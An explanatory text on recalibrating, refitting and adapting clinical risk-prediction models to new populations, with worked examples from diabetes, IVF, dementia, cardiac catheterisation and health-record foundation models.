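Analysts estimate *a* by fitting a logistic regression to local outcomes with everything except *a* held fixed, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes. In a pure prevalence shift from 30% to 10%, the fitted *a* is about −1.35, the same as the prevalence correction. Fitting *a* also works when analysts don't know why prevalence differs. In the example where selection depended only on age and obesity, the predicted risks were already right, so the fitted *a* would be about zero, while the prevalence correction would have made them wrong. Even 200 adults with 20 cases give a usable estimate, though the corrected odds could still be wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

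An intercept update cannot help when high risks are too high and low risks too low. *Logistic recalibration* adds a second number to deal with this:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Here b is the calibration slope, and a value below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. Estimating b precisely takes more patients, as the covid-19 example in the previous section showed. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that logistic recalibration leaves discrimination unchanged because patients stay in the same order. Logistic recalibration also can't correct the effect of a single predictor. If a model wrongly treats gallstones as a sign of low diabetes risk, it will still do so after recalibration.

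*Refitting* keeps the predictors but estimates every coefficient again:

new log odds = a + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applies all three methods to a model that predicts a couple's chance of having a baby over several cycles of IVF. The table gives some of the coefficients.

| | Original | Intercept update | Logistic recalibration | Refitting |
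|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Sperm injected into the egg (ICSI) | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |
| No previous pregnancy | −0.077 | −0.077 | −0.057 | −0.143 |

The intercept update changed only the constant, and by very little. Logistic recalibration multiplied all the other coefficients by about 0.75. Only refitting could remove the apparent benefit of ICSI or give more weight to a previous pregnancy.

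Refitting needs much more data because it estimates more parameters. An old rule of thumb is at least ten cases per coefficient, so a diabetes model with 20 predictors would need at least 200 cases, or about 2,000 local adults. Refitting also can't add a predictor that the original model left out. To do that, analysts have to retrain the model locally, with new predictors or a different type of model. The result is in effect a new model and needs its own external validation, which is why *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* updates only the intercept and slope. None of these methods can correct errors in the local outcome data, such as missed diagnoses.

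Recalibrating a model can work as well as refitting it, which changes more of the model. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, which studied models that hospitals update repeatedly, refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it. In the case study in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a statistical test favoured refitting, but the differences in performance were minor.

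### How recalibration can go wrong

Some recalibration methods are more flexible than a straight line on the log odds scale. *Isotonic regression* sorts the local patients by predicted risk and fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct errors of almost any shape if there is enough data, but it overfits small samples. For example, if by chance none of the 15 patients with the lowest scores has the disease, it predicts a risk of 0% for that group, and if the top three all have it, it predicts 100% for them.

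*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, 2026) compares isotonic regression with logistic recalibration, which machine learning researchers call *Platt scaling*. Both were used to recalibrate a model that predicts which people with mild memory problems will develop dementia. Bondade trained the model on 330 participants in a US research programme, half of whom developed dementia, and applied it to 411 later participants, of whom 17.8% developed it. Bondade used about half of the later group to recalibrate the model and the rest to test it.

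| | Calibration slope | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 1.72 | 0.140 | 0.851 |
| Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.117 | 0.851 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.14 | 0.120 | not given |

The original predictions were too moderate (slope above 1), although Bondade calls them overconfident. Isotonic regression, fitted to only 205 patients, about 36 of whom developed dementia, made them far too extreme. Its Brier score was nearly as good as that of Platt scaling, so most of the problem probably came from a few predictions near 0% or 100%, which affect the slope heavily. Platt scaling may also have made the predictions too extreme, but its confidence interval for the slope (0.45 to 1.00) just includes the ideal value of 1.

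Recalibration can also make a model worse for part of the population. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 20% for both women and men, but the true rates in the new area are 18% for women and 6% for men. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 12%, and an intercept update lowers both averages to about 12%. The men's predictions improve but are still twice the true rate, while the women's, which were nearly right, are now a third too low. A calibration check on the whole population would not reveal this error. Fitting a separate intercept for each sex would fix it, but requires enough cases in each.

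Templeman, Ferrat and colleagues (2025), in *A type 1 diabetes prediction model has utility across multiple screening settings*, applied a model developed in children followed since birth to relatives of people with type 1 diabetes who already had antibodies that signal early disease. About 4% of the children developed diabetes, compared with 34% of the relatives. Where the relatives' observed risk was 50%, the model predicted about 10% for those under 18 and 20% for adults. Multiplying the odds by about 9 would correct the younger group's prediction but raise the adults' from 20% to 69%, well above the observed 50%. Recalibration reduced the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.16 and left discrimination about the same, but predictions remained less accurate for adults than for children.

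### Five diabetes scores in three countries

Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, tested how much recalibration can improve existing scores in very different populations. They used five diabetes scores: one developed in Tanzania, Senegal and Guinea; the Finnish FINDRISK; the French DESIR; and two versions of the American Framingham score, a "clinical" one that includes blood tests and a "personal" one without them.

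The three cohorts were 1,607 Ghanaians (some of whom had migrated), 515 Black South Africans in Soweto, and 3,044 people in northern Sweden. No participant had raised blood sugar at the start. The outcome, dysglycaemia (prediabetes or diabetes), developed in 17.7% of the Ghanaians and 35.0% of the South Africans over about seven years, and in 27.5% of the Swedes over about ten. The table gives the expected-to-observed ratios before recalibration.

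| | Ghanaian | South African | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| African score | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| FINDRISK | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| DESIR | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Framingham, personal | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Framingham, clinical | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.78 |
| Range of AUROCs | 0.62–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59–0.61 |

Most scores predicted far fewer cases than occurred, but much of this gap arose because the scores were built to predict diabetes and were tested on dysglycaemia, which is more common. Only 6.2% of the Swedes developed diabetes, so even a score that predicted diabetes perfectly would have a predicted-to-observed ratio of about 0.23 for dysglycaemia. When Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues repeated the test with diabetes as the outcome, three scores still underestimated risk, by 6% to 74%, while DESIR and the clinical Framingham score overestimated it.

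The Swedish ratio of 1.78 has a different cause. HDL cholesterol lowers the predicted risk, but most Swedish participants had no measurement of it, so the researchers left it out of the formula. Among 664 Swedes who did have a measurement, the ratio was 0.74, so leaving out HDL cholesterol had turned an underestimate into a large overestimate.

The calibration slopes ranged from 0.23 to 0.62, so an intercept update alone would have left the predictions too extreme. Logistic recalibration brought the ratios and slopes close to 1. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell to at most 2.3 percentage points among the Ghanaians and Swedes and 3.4 among the South Africans. The researchers appear to have fitted and checked the recalibration on the same participants, which almost guarantees a ratio and slope near 1. The results would probably be only slightly worse on new participants,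 because the recalibration fits only two numbers and each cohort had at least 180 cases.

Recalibration could not improve the AUROCs, which stayed below 0.7, and this limits the scores' usefulness. In South Africa, the recalibrated scores were more useful than offering help to everyone only at risk thresholds of about 30% or more. A clinic might therefore do just as well to offer a cheap intervention, such as lifestyle advice, to everyone without using the score. For diabetes itself, all the AUROCs were above 0.7, probably because people who go on to develop diabetes differ more from healthy people at the start.

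Some errors also differed by sex. Before recalibration, FINDRISK predicted 9% of the cases that occurred in South African men and 23% of those in women, although the two sexes developed dysglycaemia at similar rates. Some miscalibration by sex remained after recalibration. The researchers suspect that FINDRISK's fixed cut-offs for waist size suit South African women poorly, since 60% of the women in the cohort had obesity.

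These were research cohorts, in which staff measured everyone's blood sugar at planned visits. If a hospital recalibrated a score using routine diagnoses, it would count patients with undiagnosed diabetes as not having the disease, and the new intercept would be too low.

### An American heart score in Paris

Refitting can improve discrimination as well as calibration. Quennelle, Malekzadeh-Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating predictive models on EHRs data*, tested the IMPACT score, which predicts complications of cardiac catheterisation in patients with congenital heart disease. Its developers built it with data from 39,725 procedures at 74 US centres. The French team applied it to 2,980 patients at a children's hospital in Paris, of whom 211 (7.1%) had a complication.

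The American score for predicting complications had an AUROC of 0.752 in the American validation data and 0.642 in Paris. The complication rate in Paris was the same as in the original American data, so there was no difference in overall prevalence to correct. Refitting the coefficients on Paris patients raised the AUROC to 0.719. For example, having only one working ventricle multiplied the odds of a complication by 1.23 in the American score and by 2.42 in the refitted one.

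Quennelle and colleagues fitted the new coefficients on 70% of the patients and got the 0.719 by testing them on the other 30%. It is less clear whether the 0.642 comes from the same 30% or from the whole group. The 30% would include only about 63 complications, which gives the 0.719 a margin of error of roughly ±0.07. The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The test also changed more than the coefficients. The researchers combined the six levels of procedure risk into a single number to keep the estimates stable. The French patients were younger than the American patients, averaging 4.9 years compared with 9.7. Trained staff had collected the American data, whereas software extracted the French data from health records and filled gaps with normal values. One measurement of blood flow through the lungs was available for only 140 of the 2,980 patients. The refitted score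 may therefore have adapted partly to the way the hospital records its patients. That is useful in Paris, but the new coefficients could predict poorly elsewhere.

### Adjusting for the target population during training

Developers can also prepare for a new population while they train the model. One method gives more weight to training patients who resemble the target population, using the weights described in the previous section. In an earlier example, a model predicted a 35% risk of diabetes for everyone with obesity because half of the hospital's patients with obesity had the severe form, compared with only one in ten people with obesity in the area. If patients with moderate obesity get a weight of 1.8 (0.9/0.5) and those with severe obesity get 0.2 (0.1/0.5), the model predicts 23%, the correct average for people with obesity in the area.

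Reweighting helps most when a model is too simple. It does not correct for selection that depends on unmeasured characteristics. Using data from six hospitals, Bertsimas and colleagues found that weights informed by a meta-analysis improved the calibration of their liver surgery models in most settings but did not materially change discrimination. The benefit was clearest when they tested a model on patients from the other hospitals combined.

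Other methods try to make a neural network learn only patterns that hold everywhere. One of them, *variance risk extrapolation*, trains the network to minimise

average error + λ × variance of the error between hospitals

where λ sets how heavily the developer penalises a network that does well at some hospitals and badly at others. The hope is that such a network will rely on signs of disease instead of local habits.

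Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, tested this method and four similar ones on real intensive care records. They trained networks on three data sources and tested them on a fourth, for three outcomes, giving 12 comparisons per method. No method consistently beat ordinary training. Variance risk extrapolation raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Swiss patients from 0.683 to 0.754, but lowered it in the other three sources, in one case from 0.804 to 0.656. The safest method, which concentrates on the hospital where the network does worst, was significantly better than ordinary training in two comparisons and never significantly worse. Three training sources may have provided too little variety for the methods to separate stable patterns from local ones.

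### Declining to predict for unfamiliar patients

A model can also withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training sample. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* proposes training two neural networks. One uses a patient's characteristics to estimate whether the patient would have been in the training sample, and the other predicts the disease. If the first network classifies a patient as unlike the training sample, the second makes no prediction and a doctor assesses the patient. A variant called MT-Net combines both tasks in one network, which helps when there are few patients. Training requires the characteristics of people left out of the sample, but not their outcomes.

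The researchers tested the method on one synthetic dataset and two real ones, a US telephone survey with diabetes as the outcome and Mexican covid-19 records. They simulated the selection in all three. Ignoring selection lowered the AUROC by about 7% on average in the synthetic data, 3% in the diabetes data and 2% in the covid-19 data. Four of the five existing corrections they tried, including two kinds of reweighting, did worse than no correction in at least one dataset. The two-network method stayed within 0.005 of the ideal AUROC in both real datasets at every selection and disease rate tested.

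That comparison favours the new method, because the researchers scored it only on the patients it accepted but scored the other methods on all patients. The result shows that the first network can recognise unfamiliar patients, but it doesn't show that predictions improve for anyone. The synthetic data were also an extreme case. Because of the way the researchers simulated selection, a pattern that predicted the disease perfectly among selected patients was exactly reversed among the others.

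The method suits a study that loses a minority of its patients. The simulations left out 5% to 40% of patients, but the regional hospital has records for only 10% of the area's adults. In the example where selection depended on age and obesity, the records included 35% of older people with obesity and 3.75% of everyone else. A network that accepted only people more likely than not to be in the records would therefore refer every adult in the area to a doctor, even though the model's predicted risks were correct for all of them. The researchers also acknowledge the ethical problem that disadvantaged groups lose whatever benefit the model brings if they make up most of the unfamiliar patients.

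### Do more hospitals solve the problem?

Rockenschaub and colleagues also measured how much it helps to train on data from several hospitals. They used 334,812 intensive care stays from four sources: a Dutch dataset, a Swiss dataset, the Boston data in MIMIC-IV, and eICU, which combines data from 208 US hospitals. The neural networks predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

Networks trained on one source lost up to about 0.2 in AUROC when tested on another. Networks trained on three sources and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best network trained on just one of the three. This is an advantage because a hospital that adopts a model cannot know in advance which single source would suit it best. The table gives the AUROCs of the networks trained on three sources.

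| Tested on | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Swiss data | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 208 US hospitals | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Boston data | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The combined networks often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would still have to recalibrate them. One reason may be that outcome rates differed. For example, kidney injury affected 19% of the Dutch patients and 42% of those in Boston.

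A larger dataset did not make up for a lack of local data. A sepsis network trained on data from the 208 US hospitals had an AUROC of 0.749 in those hospitals and 0.769 in Boston, but a network trained in Boston on little more than half as many stays reached 0.824 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison when there is enough data, since a model's AUROC can stay stable in a new population even when a local model would do better.

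Combining records from more hospitals helps with differences between hospitals, but it cannot add people who never go to one. If adults who feel well are missing from every hospital's records, they will also be missing from the combined records.

### Models pretrained on millions of health records

The largest models learn from whole medical histories. Developers turn each history into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. They then train a neural network to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. The trained network can simulate a patient's future many times. If a stroke occurs in 12 of 100 simulations, the predicted risk is 12%. Users don't need to train a separate model for each disease.

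Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a generative transformer, Delphi-2M, on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases. They then applied it unchanged to 1.93 million Danes. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a later period of the UK data. This is a small drop for a move to another country, particularly as the Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight. But AUROC measures how well a model ranks people by risk, so the comparison does not show whether the predicted risks were accurate for Danes.

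Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from how UK Biobank collected its data. Some participants had linked hospital records and others did not. For diseases that appear almost only in hospital records, the model predicted rates ten times as high, on average, for people who already had another hospital record. Part of this difference reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think part of it is an artefact of missing data. Participants also had to be alive at recruitment, when most were aged 40 to 70, so the data include no earlier deaths. This distorts the model's estimates of mortality at younger ages.

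In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained networks on the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos, Epic's database, which combines records from 310 health systems. The largest network matched or outperformed single-purpose models on most of 78 tasks, and performance kept improving with network size. A newer version, *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), has about four times as many parameters and also covers children. It predicts deaths among adults in hospices, hospitals and outpatient clinics with AUROCs of 0.821 to 0.942.

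The 2025 results do not show how well the networks would perform at a new hospital. Waxler and colleagues tested them on a random 10% of patients, so the same health systems supplied both the training and the test data. Holding out whole health systems would be a fairer test. The random split is more relevant for a hospital that already contributes to Cosmos, because the networks were trained on data from that hospital's patients. Waxler and colleagues also did not examine subgroups, and they included only patients with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, which left out many healthy people.

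Models pretrained on health records routinely get substantially worse when they move between institutions, according to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026). The paper suggests adapting them only on the kinds of patients that both institutions have, and flagging other patients for further checks. Nobody has yet established how much the two patient groups must overlap for this to work better than training a new model.

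How well adaptation works may also depend on the outcome being predicted. In *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026), networks pretrained on Taiwanese records and adapted with only a few US examples predicted heart attacks, pancreatic cancer, lupus and high blood pressure well. Predictions of readmission and intensive care admission appeared to depend more on how each institution works. Each outcome had its own network, so the experiment did not test a single general model.

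### One general model or a shared recipe

Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, argues that developers should not expect every model to work everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he distinguishes models based on biology, which should work for everyone, from models of outcomes such as readmission, which depend on how hospitals operate. For the second kind, he wants hospitals to share the steps and software for training and testing a model, and to train their own versions. Vendors have a reason to resist this because they face "an economic imperative to learn the model once and sell it 10 times". Joseph Futoma and colleagues similarly argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020 that demanding generalisability too broadly can lead researchers to overlook models that would be useful in a particular place.

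*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* supports the idea of sharing a method and using it to train a separate model at each hospital. The index predicts whether a child in hospital will soon need intensive care. The version trained on data from many hospitals had done very well on other patients from many hospitals, but did much worse at a single hospital. When researchers trained a version at that hospital using the same method and types of data, it performed very well. They note that a child's move to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local rules as well as on illness.

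The Taiwanese results also fit Shah's distinction, but biology and operations are hard to separate. His example of a biological model is the pooled cohort equations, the heart attack and stroke score whose predicted risks were less accurate in one Massachusetts sample than in the other. Diabetes is a biological outcome too, yet a model in *CardioMeta* (2026) that predicted diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease did much worse when researchers moved it from a US health survey to the Boston hospital data. The hospital patients were older and sicker, and their outcomes came from hospital records instead of standardised survey measurements. Limited training on the hospital data recovered part of the lost performance.

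A general model can rank patients well and still be of little use as delivered. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score on about 705,000 patients in three health systems. The AUROC was 0.815, but the score flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year. It also underestimated those patients' risk. A hospital could reduce both problems without training a new model, by recalibrating the score and lowering the threshold. But a lower threshold would add false alarms, and 93% of the flags were already false.

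A model trained on local data can still be wrong for the local population, as the regional hospital's diabetes model is for the surrounding area. A local model can also reproduce a hospital's poor practices, such as testing some groups too rarely.

The biggest obstacle to adapting a model is the amount of data and work it takes. Three Dutch hospitals use an intensive care readmission model that its developers trained on each hospital's own patients. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes this process as slow and costly, and warns that hospitals with few patients may struggle to get good results. Epic advises using at least 35,000 encounters to tune its sepsis model, which would exclude many small hospitals.

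A small hospital can usually only decide how much of someone else's model to change. A hospital with 20 new diabetes cases a year would need ten years to collect the 200 cases for refitting a model with 20 predictors, and by then its patients and tests might have changed. In one year, it could test 200 adults and update the model's intercept. That would make the average predicted risk roughly right, but the hospital would have too few cases to check whether the model ranks its patients well and is calibrated in each group, so it would have to trust the model on both.
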